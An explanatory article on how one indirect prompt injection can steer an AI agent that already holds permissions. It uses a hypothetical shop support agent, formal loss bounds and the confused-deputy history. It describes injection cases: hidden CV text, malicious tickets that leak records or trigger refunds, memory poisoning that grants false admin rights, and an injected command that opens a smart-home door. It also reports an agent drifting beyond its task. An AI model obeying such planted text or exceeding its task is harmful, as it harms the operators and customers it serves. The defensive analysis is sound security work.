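# Why one manipulated input can be enough to compromise an AI agent that already has permission to act

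## Agents, permissions and instructions hidden in data

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through connected tools, on behalf of a person or organisation. A language model by itself only produces text, but it can send mail if it is connected to an email account, or refund customers if it is connected to a shop's payment system. Some security researchers argue that one manipulated input can compromise such an agent because it already has permission to act. Whether they are right depends on how agents work, and much of that involves the ordinary software around the model.

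In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies count privileges among an agent's basic parts, alongside the model, the tools and the information the agent takes in.

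### How an agent acts

*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent acts. A developer first writes a description of each tool, giving its name, what it does and what values it needs. The developer's application sends these descriptions to the model together with the conversation so far. The model responds with either an ordinary answer, which ends the work, or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given values, such as a request to refund $45 on a particular order. The application runs the function with those values, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

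OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for OpenAI's models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) builds on that sequence when it defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function) and puts the results into the next prompt.

Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives a description of the refund tool and, later, the result, but never the code that runs in between. That code is a conventional program, and it must prove to the payment system that it is allowed to request refunds. Agents log in to services with secret keys or tokens, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, much as a person logs in with a password. The payment system therefore receives a well-formed request from an account it recognises.

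Some tools run outside the developer's application. When a Claude model searches the web or fetches a page, Anthropic's servers can do the fetching, and the model may search and read several times before the application receives anything. Text that a stranger wrote on a web page can therefore enter the conversation without first passing through the developer's code.

### One stream of text

At every turn of the loop, the model receives one long text containing the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, any documents the agent has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Labels mark which part is which, but they can overlap. In Anthropic's interface, for example, the results of the developer's own tools arrive inside a message of the user's type, each in a block marked as a tool result.

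These labels are a weak boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, traces the weakness to the way models combine trusted and untrusted material into a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the point by comparing a model with a database. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

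Developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than those of a web page. The training has some effect, but it only creates a tendency, which can fail. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes, which are measurements of a model's internal state, to identify which speaker the model was treating as the source of a passage. Style counted for more than the label. A command on a web page that sounded like a user's request registered internally as one, even though it was labelled as the output of a tool. The strength of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed, even when measured before the model began its response. This is better evidence than a list of successful attacks because it ties the failure to a particular mistake about who is speaking.

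Making agents ignore every instruction they find in a document, an obvious remedy, would also make them much less useful. Someone who asks an agent to install a program by following the manual wants it to obey the manual. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites tool descriptions and the add-on files that teach an agent a new skill, which are outside instructions that the agent has to follow to work at all. It is hard to tell which instructions an agent should follow because its input carries little reliable information about where each one came from.

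### Prompt injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation made the model print a phrase specified in the text instead of a translation. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Early commentators assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead place instructions in material that a model would later retrieve, and that this worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

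NIST now distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, whose words the application adds to more trusted instructions from its designer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, and the main user is often the victim. When the target is an agent, the attacker places text in that material to change what the agent does.

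David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate adds a line to his CV that human readers can't see, telling the model to approve him for interview. He has no access to the recruiter's system and only submits a CV like every other candidate, but the system puts that CV into the same prompt as the recruiter's instructions.

In that example the damage is a bad score, which a person may still notice at the interview. When a model has tools, the same kind of text can also affect its actions. Greshake and colleagues found in 2023 that injected text could control whether and how a model called other programs. An attacker needs little access to attempt this. In the threat model of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the attacker influences some web page, document or tool output that the agent will read, but has no access to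 the model's internals and has not broken into any of the trusted software around it. The model may well disregard the injected text, and researchers have to measure how often it does.

### Permissions, principals and privilege escalation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. An agent's permissions are the actions that a system will carry out when they are requested through the agent's account. These permissions can easily be broader than the agent's job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

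"Principal" needs a little more care. Saltzer and Schroeder used it for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence the one it holds accountable. When a person starts an ordinary program under her own account, the account that holds the permission and the person who wants the action go together. With an agent they can come apart: the account is the agent's, while the wish may have come from its operator, from a user or from the writer of some document. A principal, as the word applies to agents here, is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action is requested. (A program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority has a name of its own in computer security, the "confused deputy".)

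Conventional attackers can often enter a network with few permissions but then need more to reach their aims, according to MITRE, a US organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods. MITRE calls the techniques they use to gain higher-level permissions "privilege escalation". These permissions need not give total control. The examples in MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* include "root", the all-powerful administrator account on a Linux machine, but also a user account that can reach one specific system or perform one specific function.

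A Linux flaw that became public on 29 April 2026 shows the usual pattern. Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, describes its effect on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The flaw was in a component that handles cryptography in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and it let someone with an ordinary account on an affected machine become root. That person could then read other users' private files and change the machine's settings, which the system would have refused before the attack. The attack raised the person's own rights by exploiting a mistake in the code that had been there for nine years and that a corrected kernel removes. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known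 to be exploiting.

### A support agent and a stranger

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that reads the tickets customers file through a form on its website. The agent's account can look up any of the shop's 10,000 customer records, refund up to $200 per order without approval, and post replies that customers see.

On an ordinary day, a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and gives the order number. The shop's application adds the ticket to the model's stream of text, below the shop's standing instructions. The model emits a tool call to look up the customer's record, and the application runs it with the agent's credentials and adds the record to the stream. The model then issues a call to refund $45. The payment system confirms that the request comes from the agent's account and is within the limit, then pays. With a third call, the model posts an apology. No employee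 has read the ticket, because the shop wanted an agent that could handle tickets without one.

The shop is the agent's principal and has instructed it to help customers with their own orders. The tickets are material the agent reads while doing that work, so an attack through a ticket would be an indirect prompt injection. If the shop had put the same agent in a chat window, with the customer as its main user, the same words would be a direct injection by NIST's definition.

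Anyone with a web browser can file a ticket, including a stranger who has never bought anything. But the stranger can't get a record from the customer database, get a refund from the payment system, or post a reply in the shop's name.

The set-up is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies work through a similar scenario, in which one agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information while others handle billing and refunds. Their attacker gets in by compromising a scheduling component from an outside supplier, which the invented shop doesn't have. The shop's database, payment system and application all work as intended, and the stranger has stolen no password or key. He has only the form, with a text box where he can write what he likes.

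Suppose that he writes a ticket, and that this one ticket changes what the agent does. What does he gain?

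## The argument, premise by premise

If the ticket works, the stranger gains the use of the actions that the agent can take unchecked. The reasoning behind that answer has four premises:

1. The agent holds permissions that the attacker lacks.
2. The agent can exercise some of those permissions with no independent check.
3. The attacker can put text where the agent will read it.
4. That text can change which permitted action the agent chooses.

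Therefore, one successful input gives the attacker those unchecked actions.

A check is "independent" here if it relies on something other than the model's own request, such as a warehouse record of the returned lamp or the judgement of an employee who has read the ticket. The shop's payment system does check the account and the amount, but the result is the same whether a customer's lamp really arrived broken or a stranger made the story up. The $200 limit still matters because it caps each refund the agent can make without an independent check.

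The word "can" in premise 4 means only that some text will sometimes change what the agent does. The premise would hold even for an agent that disregarded 999 of every 1,000 malicious tickets. Likewise, "enough" in the conclusion means only that when an input works, the attacker needs no further break-in and doesn't have to raise anyone's access rights. It doesn't imply that most inputs work.

The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises. Under premise 4, text can change the agent's choice, but under the conclusion, an attacker can cause any of the unchecked actions. A ticket that gets the agent to pay an undeserved $20 refund might never get it to disclose a customer's address. Strictly, the premises cover only the unchecked actions that the attacker's text can bring about, so the full conclusion requires assuming that the right text could bring about any of them. A designer has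 good reason to assume this, because nobody knows how to list in advance what a model will refuse under every possible wording. But it is a worst-case assumption, and the estimate of loss below depends on it.

### The argument in symbols

Let S be the set of actions the attacker can take alone. Let G be the set of actions the agent is permitted to take, and let C be the subset of G that goes ahead without an independent check. An action includes its values, so a $45 refund on one order and a $200 refund on another are different actions.

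Before the attack, the attacker's reach is S. If the input succeeds, his reach is S ∪ C, everything in S together with everything in C. He gains whatever is in C but not in S. G does not change, because nobody has given the agent a new permission.

G may change later if C contains an action that grants permissions. MITRE lists adding roles to a cloud account as a conventional privilege escalation technique, and an agent with unchecked permission to add roles could do this on an attacker's behalf. The argument doesn't depend on this further step, which the attacker would take by using C.

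Now let p be the chance that the input succeeds, and let L(C) be the worst loss that any sequence of actions from C could cause before someone stops the agent. An input that fails causes no loss, and one that succeeds causes at most L(C). So:

expected loss ≤ p × L(C)

L(C) is close to what David C means when he equates the impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do if given the tools directly. The true expected loss may be far below the bound, because p is the chance that the input changes the agent's actions at all, and the most damaging changes may be much less likely than trivial ones. The bound applies to only one input. If an attacker can send a hundred tickets, p must be the chance that at least one succeeds, and L(C) must include the damage from every ticket that succeeds.

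L(C) ranges over sequences because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later makes the whole repository public. Neither action need look wrong on its own. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, compare such cases to an old database problem, in which someone deduces a protected fact by combining the answers to several permitted queries. They add that the comparison holds only in principle, because the usual database remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, don't carry over to an agent that combines emails, calendars and customer records.

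### What the stranger gains

In the shop's case, S is small. The stranger can file tickets, read the shop's public pages and read the replies to his own tickets. C contains the agent's lookups, its refunds of up to $200 and its replies. If the agent can also request larger refunds, which a manager must approve, those refunds belong to G but not to C.

The unchecked actions look fairly harmless individually. The largest single refund is $200. A lookup places a customer's record in the agent's conversation, where the stranger can't see it. A reply without a lookup can embarrass the shop, but it can't disclose a record the agent hasn't read. But if the agent looks up a record and then copies it into a reply to the stranger's ticket, the stranger receives another customer's address. The agent could disclose the whole database by repeating those two actions enough times.

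Refunds also add up, so the expected loss from a malicious ticket can grow even when its chance of success stays the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 10,000 customers has one order on which the agent could refund the full $200, and that a malicious ticket has a 1% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. If a successful ticket can trigger only one refund, the expected loss is at most 1% of $200, or $2. If it can trigger every refund the agent could make, the expected loss is at most 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. If an employee would certainly notice and switch the agent off after 50 refunds, the worst loss falls to $10,000 and the expected loss to at most $100.

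The stranger may not profit from this, because he has never bought anything and a refund normally goes back to the card used for the purchase. The bound measures the shop's loss, which can be large even when the attacker gains no money.

### Taking the premises away

The premises about text determine whether a manipulated input can succeed, and those about permissions and checks determine what the attacker gains if it does. Making any one premise false blocks the conclusion, but some risk remains in each case.

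**No permissions that the attacker lacks.** A holiday-planning agent might have only one tool, which fetches public web pages. A hotel owner could write text on his own site that makes the agent open other pages. But he can open those pages himself, so C lies inside S and his reach doesn't grow. He may still get the agent to recommend his hotel, much as the job candidate got a better score for his CV, and the traveller may act on the recommendation.

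An agent that only reads public pages is safe in this respect only if its conversation contains nothing private. Fetching a page also sends information, because whoever runs the server learns which address the agent requested. If the traveller has typed in her passport number, the agent could disclose it by including it in the address of a page it fetches. The hotel owner couldn't have sent that number himself, because he doesn't have it.

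Whether the premise holds also depends on who the attacker is. A shop employee who is already allowed to issue refunds gains no new refunds by planting text in a ticket, although the payment would appear under the agent's account instead of hers. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) notes that an adversary may use authority it already holds.

If a clerk must approve every lookup, refund and reply, the agent has no unchecked actions, so C is empty and the stranger's reach remains S. The stranger can still make the agent request actions, which wastes the clerk's time and gives the clerk chances to make a mistake. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmation requests lead people to approve them mechanically. A clerk who approves requests without reading them is no longer an independent check, so the actions approved this way are back in C.

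An outside attacker has no chance of success, however large C is, if the agent reads only what the shop's own staff have written. Staff could still plant text, and the agent could still go wrong without any attacker. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant also adds a new skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular pan. They class this as drift from the user's task, since nobody outside told the agent to buy one.

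It can also be hard to tell whether the attacker's text has a way in, because the text may arrive long before it has any effect. In another of their examples, an agent reads a malicious document stating that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and saves this in its memory. In a later session, Alice asks for access to a database, and the agent retrieves the note and treats her as an administrator. The document may be gone by then. Any store of notes the agent consults therefore counts as a place where it will read the attacker's text.

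A designer can limit a ticket's influence on the choice of action by having conventional code retrieve the logged-in customer's record and letting the model only draft a reply. The ticket's text can then no longer cause a refund or a lookup of someone else's record, but it can still affect the wording of the reply, which is one of the action's values. The same problem can be more serious elsewhere. Siu and colleagues imagine a recipe page containing an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment cards. The cooking assistant orders the ingredients as the user asked, but an outsider has chosen the card. To make premise 4 false, the designer has to keep the attacker's text from influencing the values as well as the choice of tool.

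### Whether anyone's privileges escalate

People who accept the whole argument still disagree about whether to call the compromise privilege escalation. Some say it isn't, because, as an Ox Security researcher put it in Infosecurity Magazine, the agent already has the permissions it needs. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry on attackers who use an agent's tools, says that this may give them "increased privileges". Both are right, because the agent gains no new permissions but the attacker may gain the use of those it already has.

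*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) draws the distinction that settles the matter, between permission and authority. A program's permissions are what it may do to the things it can access directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs it may interact with. In the paper's example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If the system's rules allow Alice to talk to Bob and she sends him copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file even though his permissions haven't changed. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

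In the shop, the agent is in Alice's position and the stranger is in Bob's. The agent has the same permissions, G, before and after the ticket. The stranger's own permissions don't change either, and the payment system would still reject a direct request from him. But his authority grows from S to S ∪ C. The Linux flaw of April 2026, by contrast, increased the attacker's own permissions on the machine.

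Miller and Shapiro point out that someone who knows only how the permissions are arranged can answer the question of whether Bob could ever read the file with a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Saying more requires knowing how Alice behaves. Before the shop deployed its agent, the answer to whether the stranger could ever cause a refund was "no". It became "maybe" on the day the shop let the agent read the web form, before anyone had written a malicious ticket. The bound on expected loss also separates permissions from behaviour, since C depends on how the permissions are arranged and p depends on how the model behaves.

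Having more authority than permission is not a fault in itself. In *Permity*, a post to a mailing list on capability security, Nicol (2026) proposed a single word to cover both permission and authority, and Alan Karp replied with an example of how they differ. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but a visitor who requests the page sees its contents because the server is meant to read the file and show it to him. Similarly, the customer with the broken lamp can't issue refunds, but her ticket brought one about, as the shop intended. The stranger's case is an attack because the shop never meant to give him that much authority. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Paradigm Regained*, made the general point in the same thread that a confused deputy is one of many bugs in which someone's actual authority exceeds the intended amount.

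Researchers who use the term "escalation" disagree about what an action must exceed to qualify. MITRE's *CAPEC-233* (2014), an entry in a catalogue of attack patterns, describes an adversary who elevates his privilege and performs an action that he is "not supposed to be authorized to perform". The stranger's refund fits the description of an unauthorized action well, but it involves elevated privilege only if "privilege" means authority.

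Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request as privilege escalation. In their test case, a smart home, guests may leave messages but may not open the front door. The owner asks the agent to read the messages, and an injected instruction tells it to open the door. Ji and colleagues found that this attack remained practical even against a defence that trains the model to resist injections. Opening the door was outside the agent's task, but the agent already had permission to do it. Read literally, the definition is very broad, since even a redundant lookup would count as escalation. It also depends on knowing the minimal set of actions for each request, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is often unknown in advance.

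*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "semantic privilege escalation" for sequences of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. An agent that looks up a customer's address and then discloses it in a reply fits this definition well, but a single undeserved refund doesn't because there is no sequence.

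Buckley and Schroeder de Witt look instead at everyone whose information influenced the action. An action escalates privilege if at least one of those people lacks permission for it, whether or not the text was malicious or looked like an instruction. This comes closest to the argument here, because it compares what happened with what the attacker could have done alone. But the lamp refund would also count as escalation, because the customer's ticket influenced it and she has no permission to issue refunds. The same would be true of the shop's ordinary business unless its access rules gave customers some such right. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that their rule can block legitimate tasks, and they claim only that it prevents escalation.

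Given this disagreement, the term "privilege escalation" is not very informative about an agent unless the writer specifies whose privileges they mean. The attacker can do more by acting through the agent, but the agent's own permissions don't change.

### Injection as authorization bypass

Surapani and colleagues prefer to call indirect prompt injection an "authorization bypass". They arrange the parties in layers, with the human user at the top, followed by the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and finally the tools and services. In a well-designed system, authority can only narrow as it passes down. An email inbox is in the bottom layer, where the agent may read it, but it also contains text from strangers. An injection succeeds when the agent treats that text as though it had the user's authority.

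The worked example begins with a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a helper agent that handles finance, but leaves out that its own task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can identify the account that made the request, but has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused it.

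"Bypass" is slightly misleading here because it suggests that the attacker got around a check. In the invoice example, every existing check gives the correct result. The attacker got past a limit that the user had in mind but no component enforced.

The review's more useful claim is that the severity of an injection depends on the authority the agent has when it is compromised, not on how sophisticated the text is. This is right about L(C), because a crude ticket and an ingenious one can cause the same worst loss if both succeed. Sophistication may still matter a great deal to p, so an estimate of risk needs to account for it. Surapani and colleagues also note that the field has no standard benchmark that scores defences by how severe the consequences of an injection could be. Researchers have worked more on measuring how often models comply.

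### How a formal framework defines the case

Siu and colleagues set out to define attacks on agents precisely, and the confused deputy is one of the attacks they define. Their model of a system includes a graph that records who may access what. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent, at an authenticated user's request, accesses a resource that the agent has permission to access but the user does not. In the notation used here, the action is in G but not in S. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show her everyone's salaries. The agent gets them from the personnel database, which it has permission to open and she does not.

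The employee in that example is the agent's own user, she has logged in, and she asks openly for what she wants. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection separately, by two conditions: the agent followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. In their example, an agent is summarising customers' emails when it reads one containing an instruction to send all the customer data to an outsider. The second condition is meant to exclude harmless instructions, such as the oven temperature in a recipe that the user asked the agent to follow.

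Siu and colleagues' formulas do not fully match how they classify two examples. They say that the salary request violates "source authorization", the requirement that instructions come from authorised sources. But their formula for that requirement is satisfied whenever the source is authenticated, as the employee is. Her missing permission would instead violate their separate rule about which information may flow where. They also say that the recipe page that picks a payment card violates source authorization, but their formula allows an unauthenticated source when the action serves the user's task, and they say that the purchase does.

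The argument needs both definitions, because only the entry on the confused deputy compares the user's permissions with the agent's, and only the entry on indirect injection involves planted text. Without a comparison of permissions, the entry on indirect injection would also apply to the holiday agent that a hotel owner sends to irrelevant public pages. The stranger's ticket combines the two definitions. The stranger lacks the agent's permissions, as the employee does, and like the writer of the malicious email, he never has to log in.

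## The confused deputy: the same flaw in a 1970s compiler

In about 1977, a customer of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, ran a compiler and wiped out the company's billing information. He didn't have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling it "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

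### How Tymshare lost its billing file

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. Tymshare kept one in a directory called SYSX, where users could run it. A user could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would write to that file with the user's permissions.

Tymshare's programmers then wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record usage statistics in a file called STAT, which was also in SYSX. For this the compiler needed a new permission, the "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, the billing information file.

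Someone learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The compiler had the license, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong, without being changed, when they gave the compiler the license. To foresee the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Even then, Hardy says, it would not have been clear what to do.

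An agent can become unsafe in the same way. Suppose the shop's agent had at first only drafted replies for employees to check. A misleading ticket could have done little more than produce a bad draft. Once the shop connects the refund tool, the same ticket can cost it $200, even though the model hasn't changed. The shop would also find this harder to foresee than Tymshare did. An engineer can read a compiler's code to find every place where it writes a file, but can't read a model's code to find every ticket that would lead it to pay.

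### One program with two authorities

Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user gave it his authority by starting it, and Tymshare gave it the license. The compiler should have used Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority it was using, and the operating system allowed anything that either one covered.

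Hardy considers three ways the compiler could check file names and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. Refusing BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another was added.

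Tymshare tried a different repair, a new system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities a request relied on. If the compiler asked to open BILL on the user's authority, the operating system would now refuse. That protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call. The rules for opening a file were already unwieldy, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time he wrote them down.

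### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone who is allowed in, and nobody can say in what capacity they are entering. On Unix, for example, a program gives a file's name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user's account the program is running under.

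The shop's agent has ambient authority over orders. The application presents a secret key to the payment system, but the same key covers every order. A refund request contains an order number and an amount, and nothing in it shows whether the shop, a customer or a stranger wanted the refund.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would permanently hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler. The compiler wouldn't have to check file names because it would no longer use them. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post also called *Capability Myths Demolished*, says that a program in such a system can get a capability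 only by starting out with it, receiving it, or creating the thing it refers to.

Hardy was not a neutral judge, because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle. He reports that Key Logic's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages of both than they gained.

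Miller and colleagues caution that even a program with separate capabilities can become confused if it tries each one until something works. To avoid this, the program has to keep track of what each capability is for. That is easy enough for a compiler, because its programmers can write one line of code that uses the STAT capability and another that uses the user's.

### Whether access lists could do the same job

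Most systems attach an access list to each resource, stating who may use it. Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that such lists don't solve the problem. Miller and colleagues argue that because a list is stored with the file and refers to users, programs need a separate way to refer to the file. A name does this but carries no permission, so the name can come from one party and the permission from another, as happened with BILL.

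Tyler Close argued more generally in *ACLs Don't* (2009) that access control lists (ACLs) can't produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. One of his examples is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site, such as her bank. The browser attaches the cookie that shows she is logged in, so the bank receives a request from a customer it recognises, with no sign that the page's author was behind it.

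These arguments met resistance. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, and Close's page for *ACLs don't* also lists a rejection. Maciej Stachowiak (2009) of Apple told Miller on a web-standards mailing list that practical considerations might outweigh a formal advantage in a particular case. Websites already relied on cookies to keep people logged in, and he knew of no practical replacement. The shop would have a similar difficulty if its payment provider accepted only account-wide keys.

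Jerry Leichter objected that *Capability Myths Demolished* picks examples that favour capabilities. His counterexample was a file that only people currently working in Area 51 may open. An access list can check this at each attempt, whereas capabilities handed out last month may be out of date. Laurie (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, replied that this could be handled by a "powerbox", a program that holds all the capabilities and decides whether to grant each request. This is a fair answer for conventional software, but it puts a program with a great deal of authority back in the middle, and access then depends on how that program decides. In the same exchange, Gutmann (2015) complained more generally that the paper's solutions didn't have to work in practice.

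None of this shows that access lists would have protected the billing file. A more serious challenge came from people who analyzed the problem formally and asked whether capabilities solve all of it.

### Attacks that capabilities don't stop

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) presents a small programming language and defines when a program in it is free of confused deputy attacks. For each item the attacker wants to change, either nothing he does must affect its final contents, or he must have been able to write those contents directly.

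By this definition, capabilities stop an attack like the one on BILL, while access lists alone don't. But Rajani and colleagues also found attacks that capabilities don't stop. In one, the deputy already has the capability for a protected record and copies into it a value from a place the attacker can write to. The attacker supplies only the contents, as in SQL injection. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected record, depending on a true-or-false setting that the attacker controls, so the attacker decides which number the deputy writes without supplying the number or the destination.

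Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities do prevent every attack in the language if the deputy never has a capability that the attacker would want it to misuse. They concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

They also proved that a different method works without the restriction. It labels every value with where it came from and tracks what influenced the program's choice of which step to run. They added this tracking to ordinary access checks, so the claim that access lists can't solve the problem is true only of access lists used alone.

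Tracking blocks some harmless programs, and it needs exceptions. Tymshare may properly charge a user more for compiling a longer source file, so it wants the user to have some influence on BILL. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark such a step as "endorsed", which removes it from the guarantee. This is reasonable for a compiler, where a fixed formula turns the source file into an amount. In the shop, the customer's ticket is supposed to influence whether the agent pays, so strict tracking would deny the lamp customer her refund. If the shop endorsed the refund step instead, the guarantee would no longer cover it, and the refund would depend on the model's judgement rather than a fixed formula.

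The proofs cover only what an attacker can make a deputy write, so they don't address a deputy disclosing private information, which may be the worse danger in the shop.

### Capabilities in the shop

Part of Hardy's remedy works well for agents. Suppose the stranger's ticket gives another customer's order number. The agent's account now covers all orders, so the refund can go through. In a capability design, the website would attach a capability to each ticket for the logged-in customer's own orders, and the agent would have no other capabilities. The lamp customer's ticket would carry a capability for her order. The stranger has never bought anything, so his ticket would carry none, and the agent could not refund the other customer's order however he worded his request.

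A test in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) shows why the permission has to come from outside the text. A legitimate component signed records that contained an attacker's instructions. The valid signatures proved who had signed the records, but not that anyone with the necessary authority wanted the instructions carried out. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the unwanted action in every trial, and GPT-5-nano did so in 62% of trials. A check outside the model blocked the action where the signing component couldn't issue capability tokens.

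The remedy is much weaker when an agent legitimately needs several capabilities at once. Suppose the shop wants its agent to spot faulty batches. For each ticket about a broken lamp, the agent gets one capability to read the records of other people who bought that lamp and another to post a reply. A stranger who files a complaint about the lamp might still get the agent to copy another buyer's address into the reply, even though each capability gives access only to the resource it was meant for.

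A conventional program could do this job with a fixed rule, such as one that lets a reply include the number of similar complaints but nothing else from the records. If the shop lets a model choose what to include, the ticket can influence that choice. The model is then in a similar position to the deputy that writes 41 or 42, except that it has far more than two options and nobody has listed them.

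Capability systems for AI agents have the same limit. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) describe a system that issues a short-lived capability for each approved tool call. In their banking example, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment, but it doesn't fix the recipient, and one payment to the wrong person is enough to do harm. They say that narrow capabilities are insufficient on their own, and add a check that rejects a recipient who appears only in untrusted material. This check suits a user who has told the agent whom to pay, but is less useful to a shop whose agent must learn from outsiders whether a lamp arrived broken. *DelegateGuard* (2026), another capability design for agents, also treats capabilities as a complement to labels that restrict where data may go.

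### What is old and what is new

Whether an attack on an agent counts as a confused deputy problem depends partly on the definition. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) counts any case in which a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, and the deputy uses it because of the user's request. The stranger's refund clearly qualifies. Unfortunately, so does the compiler's normal operation, because it wrote to STAT each time a user ran it, and the user had no right to write to that file.

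In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a thread that Miller began in 2026, Alan Karp defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". This excludes the statistics file, because its name, STAT, was built into the compiler. The definition covers a ticket with someone else's order number, but it doesn't obviously cover the agent that looks for faulty batches, since that agent may itself choose the record it discloses.

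Karp also says that least privilege, the rule that a component should hold only the permissions its task needs, has nothing to do with confused deputies. He is right that the rule doesn't prevent the confusion, but it is still worth following because it can limit the damage. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to STAT, a user could still have named STAT as his output file and ruined the statistics, but the billing information would have survived.

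Surapani and colleagues list three ways agents differ from the operating-system case. An agent's decision depends on a prompt and is probabilistic, authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the malicious request arrives inside a document or message instead of as an explicit call. Only the first looks new, because Close's argument already concerned chains of more than two principals, and in cross-site request forgery the malicious request arrives inside a web page that the victim's browser loads.

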